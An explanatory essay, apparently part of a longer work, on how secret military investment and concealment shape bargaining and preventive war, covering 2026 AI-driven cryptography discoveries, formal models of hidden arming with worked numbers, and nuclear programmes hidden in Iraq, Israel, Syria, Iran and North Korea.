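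AI may affect older military secrets less than people expect. *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'* (Sanchez, 2026) examined new technologies that might expose missile submarines and found that only AI processing of passive sonar signals would improve detection, and only gradually. A government that hinted at a sudden AI breakthrough in submarine tracking would therefore struggle to be believed, even if the hint were true.

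### The cryptography findings of 2026

In 2026 AI models became good enough at mathematics to find weaknesses in the methods that keep online data private. At first the results were published openly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from July, described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to acquire this skill, because the world was still choosing its next generation of cryptographic standards.

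Later findings did affect systems in use, and the companies kept them secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies thought they could plausibly break encryption with enough compute, though they had not done so. Their talks with the government had been going on since the summer.

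On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American government communications, urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that can withstand quantum computers. The agency disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some current systems but did not describe them. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected the reactions. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and told people to assume the problem covered RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two older methods in wide use. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat.

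The New York Times then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the NSA had gone further. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency had asked both companies weeks earlier to halt the research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the NSA. VandeHei also reported that the administration had requested a pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. By 8 December the NSA was disputing such reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

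The companies announced no pause. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December, they said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

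The companies admit the concealment, but several motives could explain it. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. A code-breaking agency might also want to keep a flaw for its own use, although the NSA's advisory counts against that, because an agency that cared only about reading foreign messages would have let its rivals go on using the weak methods. The months of silence before the advisory are harder to interpret. Officials could have used them to prepare a warning or to exploit the flaws, though there is no public evidence that they exploited them. The missing dates would help outsiders work out how long officials had known about the flaws.

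Tracking Soviet submarines endangered only the Soviet Union, but a flaw in shared cryptography also endangers the country that finds it. If Washington had stayed silent to read Chinese messages, American banks and agencies would have remained exposed to anyone else who found the flaw. Delay also adds to the harm because, as the NSA warned, adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later.

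Disclosing the danger and the remedy while hiding the method is a reasonable compromise here. Users can protect themselves without knowing how the attack works, because the newer standards do not share the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. The compromise would be much less satisfactory for a flaw with no known remedy. This approach also caused some confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements.

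VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He could not find out why the administration keeps this secret. If he is right, foreign governments that judge American AI by its released models will underestimate it, whether or not the administration intends that.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, supports careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research itself. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she argues that people can trust cryptography largely because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it. She also doubts that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If they don't, a pause would leave the weaknesses in place for an adversary to find. Goldwasser co-founded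 a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies that cited her in their statement have their own reasons to keep working, though neither interest makes the argument wrong.

The best argument for a pause is that it would leave less research for rivals to steal. If American laboratories are far ahead, their files may be a rival's quickest route to a working attack. A pause therefore makes sense if, during the months that users need to change their systems, theft is more likely than independent discovery. If Chinese laboratories are close behind, a pause would mainly deprive defenders of warning. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports Goldwasser, but both had frontier models, so this is weaker evidence about how soon a laboratory with less capable models would succeed. Confining the work to a small team, as the NSA reportedly asked, would reduce the risk of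 theft without stopping the research, but it would exclude most of the independent experts whose scrutiny Goldwasser values.

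## How hidden investment creates uncertainty and preventive war

In the models so far, one state starts out knowing more about its own strength or resolve than the other does. But states also choose how strong to become, so even if neither has secrets at the outset, either can create them by arming where the other cannot see.

*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that begin with no private information, invest in military capacity and then bargain. Across a large class of models, it finds that each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. This would help explain why governments spend heavily on military secrecy and often disagree about the balance of power.

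### Why a predictable level of arms does not last

Suppose B is sure that A has built 100 missiles, although it cannot see them. B offers a settlement that reflects A's strength, and they avoid war. But A would have received the same offer without building the missiles, so it could have saved the money. If B is instead sure that A has built nothing, A may gain by arming secretly and fighting an opponent that underestimates it. In either case, A has a reason to do something other than what B confidently expects. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) concludes that no reasonable model can combine secret arming with certain peace.

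Meirowitz and Ramsay, in *Investing in Failure*, give an example with only two levels of strength. Two states dispute $100, and an institution offers each half. If either refuses, they fight. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that arming costs $15 and that an armed state gets $70 from fighting an unarmed one, which gets $10. Two armed states would get only $20 each from fighting, because their war is so destructive, and two unarmed states would get $30 each.

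If neither state arms, each can settle for $50. But a state that secretly armed and refused the offer would make $55 after paying for its weapons. If both armed and then settled, each would have $35, though either could have had $50 by not arming. In one stable pattern, each state arms half the time and refuses the offer whenever it has armed. Each then expects $30 whether or not it arms, and the chance of war is 75 per cent, because they fight unless both are unarmed. Both would be better off if neither could arm in secret.

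The risk of war is so high partly because the institution cannot offer a strong state more than half. The risk also depends on the price of weapons. If arming cost $18, each state would arm only 20 per cent of the time and the chance of war would fall to 36 per cent. At $20, neither state would gain by arming, so both would predictably stay unarmed.

Meirowitz and colleagues explain that a government's deliberate choice of forces can look random from outside when it depends on costs and benefits that the other side does not know exactly. They also offer an interpretation that fits AI research fairly well, in which a state invests in an uncertain technology and only that state learns whether it worked. The rival might know how much the state had spent and still not know how strong it had become.

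Their main result is that direct peace talks raise the overall chance of war when arming is neither very cheap nor very expensive. Talks make a given dispute less likely to end in war, but this makes arming less risky, so more states arm. A mediator can do better by hearing each side privately and sometimes keeping a strong state from learning that its opponent is weak. More openness between the two sides is therefore not always safer, at least when it comes only after they have armed.

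Making weapons visible may not be enough to secure peace. In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) studied countries that see each other's forces before deciding whether to fight. If two countries had matching forces and never fought, one could save money by cutting its forces slightly, since the other wouldn't start a costly war over so small an advantage. Lasting peace is therefore almost impossible in their model unless war is very expensive. However, the model rules out binding agreements, which would prevent war.

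### When a rival can attack before the weapons are ready

Many weapons take years to develop, so a rival that suspects a secret programme has time to attack it. Debs and Monteiro (2014) model this situation in *Known Unknowns*. They argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment rather than economic growth, to which theorists had often traced preventive war. A state chooses whether to invest, so the threat of attack may deter it from doing so.

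In the model, a target secretly decides whether to arm, at cost k. Its rival sees a warning sign with probability s if the target arms, and never sees one otherwise. The rival then either attacks or offers a settlement. Attacking means a loss of C for the rival but stops any new weapons from coming into use. If the target has armed and the rival does not attack, the target later gets better terms because of the weapons, a gain of E for the target and an equal loss for the rival.

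If E is less than k, the weapons are not worth buying. If E is more than k but less than C, the target buys them and the rival accepts this, because it would lose more by attacking than by making the concessions. War becomes possible only when E is greater than both k and C.

The rival will then attack if it sees a sign of the programme. Suppose it attacks only then. The programme escapes notice with probability 1 − s, so arming is worth (1 − s)E to the target on average. If this is no more than k, the target does not arm and there is peace. This is always the outcome under perfect transparency (s = 1), because the rival would be certain to see the programme and stop it.

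If (1 − s)E is greater than k, neither side can act predictably. If the target always armed, the rival would always attack, and the target would waste its money. If the target never armed, the rival would have no reason to attack without a sign of arming, and the target could then profit by arming. So the target must arm some of the time, and the rival must sometimes attack without seeing any sign of it.

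Let q be the probability that the target arms. When no sign appears, the probability that it has armed anyway is q(1 − s)/(1 − qs). The rival has no preference between attacking and waiting when this probability, multiplied by E, equals C. Solving for q gives

q = 1/(s + (1 − s)E/C).

Let r be the probability that the rival leaves the target alone when it sees no sign. The target has no preference between arming and not arming when (1 − s)rE equals k, so

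r = k/((1 − s)E).

Suppose the prize is worth 1, E is 0.4, C is 0.2 and k is 0.05. If the rival has an even chance of detecting a programme, the target arms two-thirds of the time. The rival detects half of those programmes and attacks, which leads to war in a third of all cases. In the other two-thirds, the rival detects nothing but still attacks three-quarters of the time. The total chance of war is 83 per cent, and 30 per cent of the wars are against a target that had not armed.

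| Chance of detecting a programme (s) | Target arms | Rival attacks after seeing no sign | War | Share of wars against an unarmed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 75% | 83% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 38% | 79% | 8% |
| Just under 0.875 | 89% | almost never | 78% | almost none |
| 0.875 or more | never | never | none | none |

### What better detection changes

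At first, better detection makes the target more likely to arm. A rival that has seen no sign of a hidden programme attacks only if it thinks one is at least 50 per cent likely, since C is half of E. As its detection improves, seeing no sign reassures it more, so the target can arm more often before the rival becomes suspicious enough to attack. But once s reaches 0.875, a secret programme is so likely to fail that it is no longer worth the cost.

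As detection improves from none to the threshold, the chance of war falls only from 88 to 78 per cent. The larger benefit is that the rival makes fewer mistakes. When it can detect nothing, half of all wars are against an unarmed target, but almost none are when s is just below 0.875.

The sudden change to peace depends on both sides knowing s, which real governments would have to guess. If a target thought its rival's spies were worse than they were, it might arm even above the threshold. The threshold also depends on k, the cost of arming. If k were 0.15 instead of 0.05, a detection chance of 0.625 would be enough to keep the peace, because the target would have more to lose. If k were 0.01, the chance would have to be 0.975.

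The peaceful outcome also depends on the model's assumption that there are no false alarms. If false alarms are possible and the target never arms, every sign of a programme is false, so the rival has no reason to attack. The target could then arm safely, so good detection no longer guarantees peace, although it still helps a great deal. Suppose the rival detects 90 per cent of real programmes but also sees a sign 10 per cent of the time when there is no programme. With the other numbers unchanged, the target arms 10 per cent of the time and the chance of war is a little over one in six. Half of those wars are against an unarmed target.

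Debs and Monteiro also found that when preventive wars are more effective, they are more likely to hit states that are not arming. The simple version gives a similar result when the cost of war falls. If C drops from 0.2 to 0.1 while s stays at 0.5, the target arms 40 per cent of the time instead of 67 per cent. But the rival needs less suspicion to attack, and the share of wars against an unarmed target rises from 30 to 56 per cent. A state that could attack effectively at low cost would deter some programmes but also attack more unarmed states by mistake.

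The rival could instead offer the target concessions in return for not arming. In a longer version of the model, Debs and Monteiro show that such concessions can sometimes keep the peace. They can also fail, because the larger the concessions are, the more reason the rival has to attack to avoid making them.

### Lake's objection

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The political scientist David Lake, who had published his own account of the war, welcomed the model but thought it left out the most important causes. The model relies on the attacker being uncertain, but Lake argued that the Bush administration was convinced Iraq was developing forbidden weapons. He also thought the model didn't explain why Saddam Hussein did so little to clear himself. Debs and Monteiro replied that it is hard to prove a negative. Lake agreed, but said Saddam's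 ambiguity was deliberate and aimed at both Iran and his opponents at home.

The model can still apply when a rival is convinced that a programme exists, since the rival attacks whenever it thinks one is likely enough. In the worked example, a government would attack whether it was 60 or 95 per cent sure. But how it became so sure matters, because Debs and Monteiro assume that the rival draws sensible conclusions from what it sees and fails to see. If officials instead treat the absence of evidence as proof of good concealment, better detection will not reassure them.

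Lake also complained that the administration had badly underestimated what it would cost to govern Iraq after the war. A mistake like this can cause a war that the model would otherwise rule out. A rival that thinks C is 0.2 when it is really 0.5 may attack to avoid losing 0.4, although it would be better off letting the target arm. These criticisms seem strongest against the model as an explanation of one particular war, and weaker against its account of why states arm in secret and why their rivals might attack without proof.

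### States that choose how much to learn

A state may also have to find out how strong it is, through secret exercises, weapons tests or fighting in someone else's war. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can pay to learn its own strength before its opponent makes it an offer. The opponent does not know whether the state has done so.

Suppose war is equally likely to be worth $60 or $20 to a state. If the state does not know which, it will accept $40, so its opponent has no reason to offer more. But if the state learned that war was worth $60, it could refuse the offer and fight, gaining $20. There is a one-half chance of this, so the information is worth $10 on average. If the offer were $50 or $30, the information would be worth only $5. By offering the least that an uninformed state would accept, the opponent gives the state the greatest incentive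 to become informed.

If learning its own strength takes many resources, the state never does it, and both sides remain equally ignorant and at peace. If it takes few, the state always does it, and sometimes finds that it would rather fight. The chance of war is highest in between, when the opponent cannot tell whether the state has learned its strength. The opponent may then make a low offer, hoping the state has learned that it is weak. A state that had not learned its strength would reject that offer, because it would still expect an average result from war.

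Private information can sometimes make war less likely, although it is commonly thought to make war more likely. A state that learns it is weak may accept a settlement it would otherwise have refused. Secret arming does not have this effect, because it can only make a state stronger than its opponent expected.

The theory may be relevant to governments that secretly test unreleased AI models. They could discover that a model is much better or worse at a military task than anyone had assumed, and a foreign government might not know about the test. The theory suggests that secret testing can create private information even in a country that is not secretly building anything. It does not imply that governments should stop testing, since they have other good reasons to test, including safety.

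### How well the theory fits AI

The assumed delay between investment and advantage fits AI fairly well. Developers pay for chips and research before they have a better model, and armed forces then need time to learn how to use it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models a race between AI companies, adds a lag between building a capability and deploying it, when competitors cannot see the capability. A company can use that time to extend its lead before anyone responds, so a longer lag makes breaking an agreement to slow down more tempting. In Debs and Monteiro's model, delay gives the rival time to attack, but with AI, part of that time may pass before the rival knows it has a reason to respond.

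The idea of partial detection also fits AI, although s would differ greatly between the parts of an AI programme. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that outsiders can estimate the capacity of data centres from satellite images and other open sources. Without spies inside the project, they would find it much harder to learn what algorithms a data centre is running or what a rival's models can do. A large cluster is also expensive, whereas a new training method may cost relatively little to develop. In the model, a high chance of detection and a high k both make a secret programme easier to deter, so a rival has a better chance of deterring a secret cluster than secret research on algorithms.

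It is less clear that E would exceed C. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the United States and China would probably not go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. It also predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence, which would lower their estimate of E. If war would cost more than the other side's AI could take from them, the model predicts that both states will invest and neither will attack. Sabotage would have a lower cost than war, so it could still be worthwhile.

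Debs and Monteiro's model fits AI progress poorly. Its target makes one decision that leads to one large shift in power, but AI companies make many smaller advances. Suppose a gain of 0.4 arrives in eight steps of 0.05. No single step would justify an attack that costs 0.2, even though the rival would have attacked to prevent a single gain of 0.4. A rival could anticipate the total, but it would have to act on a forecast, and there might be no obvious moment to attack.

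Commercial motives are a bigger difference. In the model, the target pays k only to become stronger, whereas AI companies build data centres mainly to make money. If the expected profits exceed the cost, k is in effect negative, and even perfect detection will not stop the target from investing. This is partly because an attack in the model leaves the target no worse off than a settlement would, apart from the money it spent on arming. A real attack on a data centre would destroy something valuable, so the threat of one might still deter some investment.

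Commercial use also makes false alarms much more likely, because a data centre built to serve customers can look like one built for a military project. Even a rival that could see exactly what the computers were doing might fear how the other state would use its lead, a concern discussed in *Demonstrating Restraint*.

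## Nuclear programmes concealed under threat of attack

A state that fears an attack on its weapons programme has a reason to hide it, as the formal model of secret arming predicts. The record of such concealment is fullest for nuclear weapons, because inspectors, defectors and captured archives later exposed much of what governments had hidden. Attacks on nuclear sites are relatively rare, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, but several governments took extensive measures to avoid them.

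### Iraq after the Osirak raid

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started running. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb.

The Osiraq reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for a bomb. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) collected estimates of how much it could have made, from 1 kilogram a year (the CIA) to 8 (Israel). Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. French technicians were at the site every day, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would have visited as often as every two weeks. To make enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times without anyone noticing.

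The raid therefore removed the part of Iraq's nuclear work that outsiders could watch most easily. Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures are round and are a poor measure of progress, but they suggest a very large expansion.

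Iraq switched from plutonium to enriched uranium, which it could produce without a reactor. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the new work went ahead elsewhere. Reiter also reports that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse their buildings and mask heat that reconnaissance might detect. Some of the new work still took place in the same complex as the bombed reactor, Tuwaitha, where the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes numerous buildings for enrichment research.

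Scholars disagree about how much of this the raid caused. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses new Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Reiter says Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whom several people with knowledge of the programme accuse of exaggerating. Iraq declared that its leaders chose enrichment only after the bombing, according to the Arms Control Association, but it had an interest in blaming Israel, and its scientists had begun evaluating the technology earlier. Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter agree that the effort intensified after the raid and that inspectors could no longer see it.

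The CIA's 1983 assessment *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* called Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range nuclear ambitions. The CIA was right about the ambitions, but the United States did not learn the scale of Iraq's enrichment work until after the 1991 war.

The secret programme was inefficient. Braut-Hegghammer calls the raid's effects mixed, because it also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. In her War on the Rocks essay *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, she recounts that Iraqi scientists promised Saddam in 1985 an unspecified major breakthrough by 1990. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, and nobody wanted to tell him. She blames weak institutions, which left Saddam dependent on what his scientists chose to report. Foreign governments were therefore trying to estimate Iraq's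 progress when Saddam himself did not know it.

Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel then took over and bought equipment from Germany and other countries, despite Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and plans for 1,000 more. Jafar thought they would be ready by 1993 or 1994, which would have given Iraq enough material for one bomb.

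Instead, Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The coalition's bombers missed significant parts of the enrichment programme because planners did not know about them, as Bennett Ramberg explains in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Inspectors found and destroyed the rest. Iraq had kept most of the programme secret for about ten years, and might have done so for longer if it had not invaded Kuwait.

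### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

The ceasefire of 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and let inspectors verify that it had done so. In return, the UN Security Council could lift its sanctions but did not have to. Iraq's weapons scientists recommended a full confession, since inspectors with free access would find such large programmes anyway. Kamel overruled them, as Braut-Hegghammer recounts in a talk, *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023). He decided to admit only what he thought foreign governments already knew.

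The cover-up failed almost at once. Inspectors photographed a long convoy of trucks leaving a site, carrying equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, offered Iraqi officials an excuse by suggesting they might have misread the UN resolution. They told him there was no programme, but soon admitted there had been one.

In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was obstructing inspectors mainly to preserve its future options, and less from fear of revealing its past. Braut-Hegghammer considers this a sensible reading of that summer's events, but criticises analysts for never seriously revisiting the judgment, even as Iraq gradually concealed less.

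Iraq had also destroyed chemical and biological weapons without UN supervision, so it could not easily prove they were gone. Saddam later told his American interrogators this had been a mistake.

In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Most agencies thought Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. The Energy Department's experts doubted one of the main pieces of evidence, aluminium tubes that other analysts believed were for centrifuges.

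The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no such stockpiles. In 2004 Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for them, reported that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had decayed since. He also concluded that Saddam hoped to recover the capability once sanctions ended and had left doubts about his weapons partly to deter Iran.

It is well established that Iraq had no active programme, but Saddam's motives are less clear. He told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react. That fits Duelfer's account, although as a prisoner he had reasons to present his decisions as strategy. His explanation fits less well with the declaration of about 12,000 pages that Iraq gave the UN in December 2002, which denied that it had any banned weapons. If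 Saddam was still bluffing Iran by then, the bluff relied on gaps in Iraq's documentation.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) gives another explanation. Continued denial kept the sanctions in place, but every new admission proved that Iraq had lied before and also made relief less likely. By 2002, new admissions would have strengthened the case for war. Saddam also struggled to make his own officials cooperate. Ministers spent hours assuring staff that the order to help the inspectors was genuine, yet some people still hid documents, a few of them in their gardens, and some hoped to profit from the documents later. Not all of Saddam's senior officials believed him when he said the weapons were gone.

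Reid Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors* adds that Baghdad doubted the United States would let the sanctions end, whatever Iraq did. Iraqi leaders also suspected that foreign intelligence services were using the inspections to spy on them. Together, these accounts explain much of Iraq's behaviour without assuming a deliberate bluff. The wish to deter Iran probably mattered, but it seems to explain Saddam's reluctance to expose his weakness in the 1990s better than it explains the muddled disclosures in the last months before the war.

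Saddam accepted great risk even though the Gulf War had shown that his army could not resist the United States. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram, 2020) suggests that he was also thinking of Operation Desert Fox, the four days of bombing with which the United States answered his obstruction of inspectors in 1998. In Schram's model, a state decides how far to push a weapons programme without knowing whether its rival will tolerate it, damage it with a limited strike or start a war. If the rival is visibly good at limited strikes, the state may expect one of those instead of a war and push further, so a rival that gets better at limited strikes can weaken its own threat of war.

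Schram offers this only as a possible account of Saddam's thinking. It fits the years from 1998 to 2002, when Iraq kept inspectors out, but it fits less well with Saddam's agreement in September 2002 to let them back in, apparently because he now took the threat of invasion seriously.

Debs and Monteiro argue that the attacks of 11 September 2001 undermined the Bush administration's trust in its intelligence agencies' ability to detect threats in time. The administration then demanded conclusive evidence that Iraq had disarmed, which the inspectors could not supply. This helps to explain why the war came when it did, even though the evidence about Iraq had changed little. But their theory takes as given how dangerous the administration thought a nuclear Iraq would be.

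### Israel's reactor at Dimona

Israel had hidden its own nuclear programme. In 1957 France agreed to help it build a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, with an underground plant for extracting plutonium. American reconnaissance aircraft photographed the construction, but American officials did not identify it until 1960. Israeli officials had described the site as a textile factory and later as a metallurgical research centre. In December 1960 Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion acknowledged the reactor and said it was for peaceful purposes.

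President Nasser of Egypt threatened to attack if Israel sought the bomb, but Israel had more to fear from losing American support. It agreed to let American scientists visit its reactor at Dimona, which they did about once a year for most of the 1960s. Israel arranged the dates and guided the visitors, who saw the reactor but found no plant for extracting plutonium. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported in *The Samson Option* (1991) that the Israelis had walled off access to the underground levels and built a false control room to make the reactor look less powerful than it was.

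Israel had probably assembled its first crude devices by the crisis of May 1967. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor declare its weapons, and the visits stopped. The public got its first detailed view of the programme in 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs of the underground plant.

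It is unclear how thoroughly the visits deceived Washington. Some American officials suspected that Israel was building a bomb and knew how limited the visits were. A reassuring report spared them a confrontation with a friendly government, so they had little reason to press for a better inspection. The inspectors in Iraq after 1991, by contrast, came from governments that expected Iraq to cheat.

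### The Syrian reactor

Around 2001, Syria began building a reactor with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates. Its design resembled that of North Korea's Yongbyon reactor, which makes plutonium for weapons. The builders enclosed it in ordinary walls and a roof so that it looked like an industrial building from above, and ran its water pipes underground. Syria did not surround the site with air defences or an obvious security perimeter, since either would have drawn attention.

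Israel had photographs from inside the building by the spring of 2007, reportedly after its agents copied them from a Syrian official's computer. On 6 September it bombed the site. According to Schram, Israel first disabled Syrian air defences with a cyberattack, a capability that Syria probably did not know Israel had. He adds that even if Syria had suspected it, Syria could not have known whether Israel would use it there. Each side was therefore hiding something that would have affected the other's decisions.

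Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared away the wreckage and built another structure on the site. Israel did not officially acknowledge the strike until 2018. Its silence made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate, since he did not have to admit publicly what he had lost. The United States published some of the photographs in April 2008, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

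There is strong evidence that Syria built a reactor, but weaker evidence that it was for weapons. American officials inferred that it was because the reactor was poorly suited to generating electricity or doing research. But they found no plant in Syria for extracting plutonium, and said in 2008 that they had only low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. The strike seems to have ended the effort. Ramberg argues that an attack can do this when a country, like Syria but unlike Iraq, lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild.

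### Iran's sites at Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Independent analysts used satellite images to identify it as an enrichment plant. When inspectors visited in February 2003, they found a small number of working centrifuges and underground halls with room for tens of thousands more. Iran said that it did not have to declare the plant until six months before it brought in nuclear material. That was a defensible reading of the rules it had accepted, but Iran had broken those rules elsewhere by testing centrifuges with undeclared uranium at Kalaye Electric, a Tehran workshop that it first described as a watch factory. Inspectors found traces of enriched uranium there even though Iran had renovated the building.

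Iran built a second enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. The American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009. Iran had written to the IAEA about it a few days earlier, probably because it had learned that they knew. American officials said they had been watching the site for several years, so Iran's rivals were also concealing how much they had found out. The plant was to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb. This suggests a military purpose, though Iran said it had built a protected site because of threats to bomb its other nuclear sites.

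Iran accepted strict limits and much closer inspection in a 2015 agreement. The IAEA was still certifying Iran's compliance when President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Iran then expanded its enrichment in stages, mostly openly. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade and enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

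On 12 June 2025, Iran announced another enrichment plant in a secure location, which inspectors had not yet visited. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June American bombers struck nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, Fields noted warnings that the strikes might, like the Osirak raid, push the programme underground and make a bomb more attractive to the government.

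Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites, but not to the three that the United States had bombed. In November the agency's board demanded that Iran account for its enriched uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. By then the IAEA had been unable to verify the stockpile for five months.

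The strikes damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium but left its rivals knowing less about what remained. Before June 2025, inspectors could measure the stockpile to within a fraction of a kilogram. Afterwards, foreign governments had to rely on satellite images and spies. None of this proves that Iran has started a secret weapons programme. Even without one, Iran has a motive to hide the uranium's location, because anything it declares might become a target.

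### Why North Korea displayed its weapons

North Korea hid its nuclear work while it was under way and then showed off the results. In 2002 American officials accused it of having a secret enrichment programme, which it later denied. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and in January 2004 it let Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, handle a jar of what it said was plutonium metal. It announced that it had nuclear weapons in February 2005 and tested one in October 2006. In 2010 it showed Hecker a modern enrichment plant, whose existence surprised him.

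North Korea had to let its rivals know about the bomb to deter them. It could also risk being open earlier than Iraq or Syria could. Debs and Monteiro point out that if the United States had launched a preventive attack, North Korea's conventional forces could have done great damage to it and its allies. They add that nuclear weapons changed the situation less than they would have in Iraq, since the United States already had few good options for using force against North Korea.

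North Korea's nuclear tests displayed its capability but also let outsiders measure it. Instruments around the world recorded the first test at less than a kiloton, well short of the 4 kilotons that North Korea had reportedly told China to expect. Later tests were much larger. North Korea still hides the number and location of its warheads, which makes them harder to destroy.

### How often hiding succeeds

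*Seeking the Bomb* (2022), by the political scientist Vipin Narang, classifies the ways states have sought nuclear weapons. One of them is "hiding", which means developing weapons in secret in the hope of presenting other countries with a finished bomb before they can stop it. States choose hiding when they have decided to build a bomb, fear attack or severe economic punishment, and have no great power to protect them. Hiding is slower, because the fastest methods often need large facilities or foreign suppliers that others may notice.

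Iraq and Syria were hiders in this sense, and neither got the bomb. South Africa is the only one of Narang's hiders that did. It built six devices and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk revealed them in 1993. It did not hide perfectly, since a Soviet satellite spotted its Kalahari test site in 1977. Narang classes Israel and North Korea separately, as sheltered pursuers, because a major power with other interests at stake tolerated or shielded their programmes. This helps explain why their secrecy did not have to be very good.

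Only one programme succeeded, but discovery may not have caused all the failures. Libya tried for three decades and never came close to a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer found that its scientists often did not turn up for work, and that technicians left new equipment in its packaging because they feared power fluctuations. A competent state hiding its programme might have a much better chance of success than the overall record suggests.

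The record also leaves out any programme that nobody found. Suppose historians know of ten hidden programmes, of which nine were discovered before producing a bomb and one succeeded. If another five governments started in secret, gave up and destroyed their files, the true discovery rate would be 60 per cent, not 90, and the true success rate about 7 per cent, not 10. Leaving out those five would therefore make programmes look harder to hide, and more likely to produce a bomb, than they really were.

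A state that builds a bomb in secret is less likely to stay missing from the historical record, because it will usually reveal the bomb eventually. But South Africa kept its weapons secret for more than ten years and chose when to reveal them. If President F. W. de Klerk had said nothing, historians might now be less certain that any state had built a bomb in secret.

### What hid the programmes and what exposed them

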